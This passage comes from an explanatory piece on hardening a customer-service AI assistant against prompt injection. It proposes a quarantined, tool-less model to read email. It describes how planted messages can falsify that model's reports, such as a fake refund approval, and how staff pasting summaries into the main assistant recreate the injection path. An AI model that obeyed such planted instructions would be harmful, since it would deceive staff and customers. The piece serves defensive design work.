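The third change is to have a quarantined model read e-mail. This model has no tools and can't open the customer database, so a planted message can only falsify what the model reports. A false report can still deceive a worker into believing, for example, that a manager has approved a refund.

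Staff lose some of the assistant's functions at each step. The assistant can still check whether Ms Okafor's refund has gone out and send her an apology, because the payment and her address are in the customer database. But it can't mention the missed holiday she described in her ticket, tell a manager how many customers complained about late refunds this week, or suggest a reply based on how a colleague handled a similar case. Staff have to open the ticket system for that, as they did before they had an assistant.

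The quarantined model could restore part of this by showing the worker a summary of a ticket. Busy workers will then be tempted to paste the summary into the staff assistant's chat, where it would count as their own request. This is the failure that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between agents, except that here a person passes the text along. A button that sends the ticket to the assistant as an untrusted variable would spare workers from copying the text and keep it labelled as untrusted.
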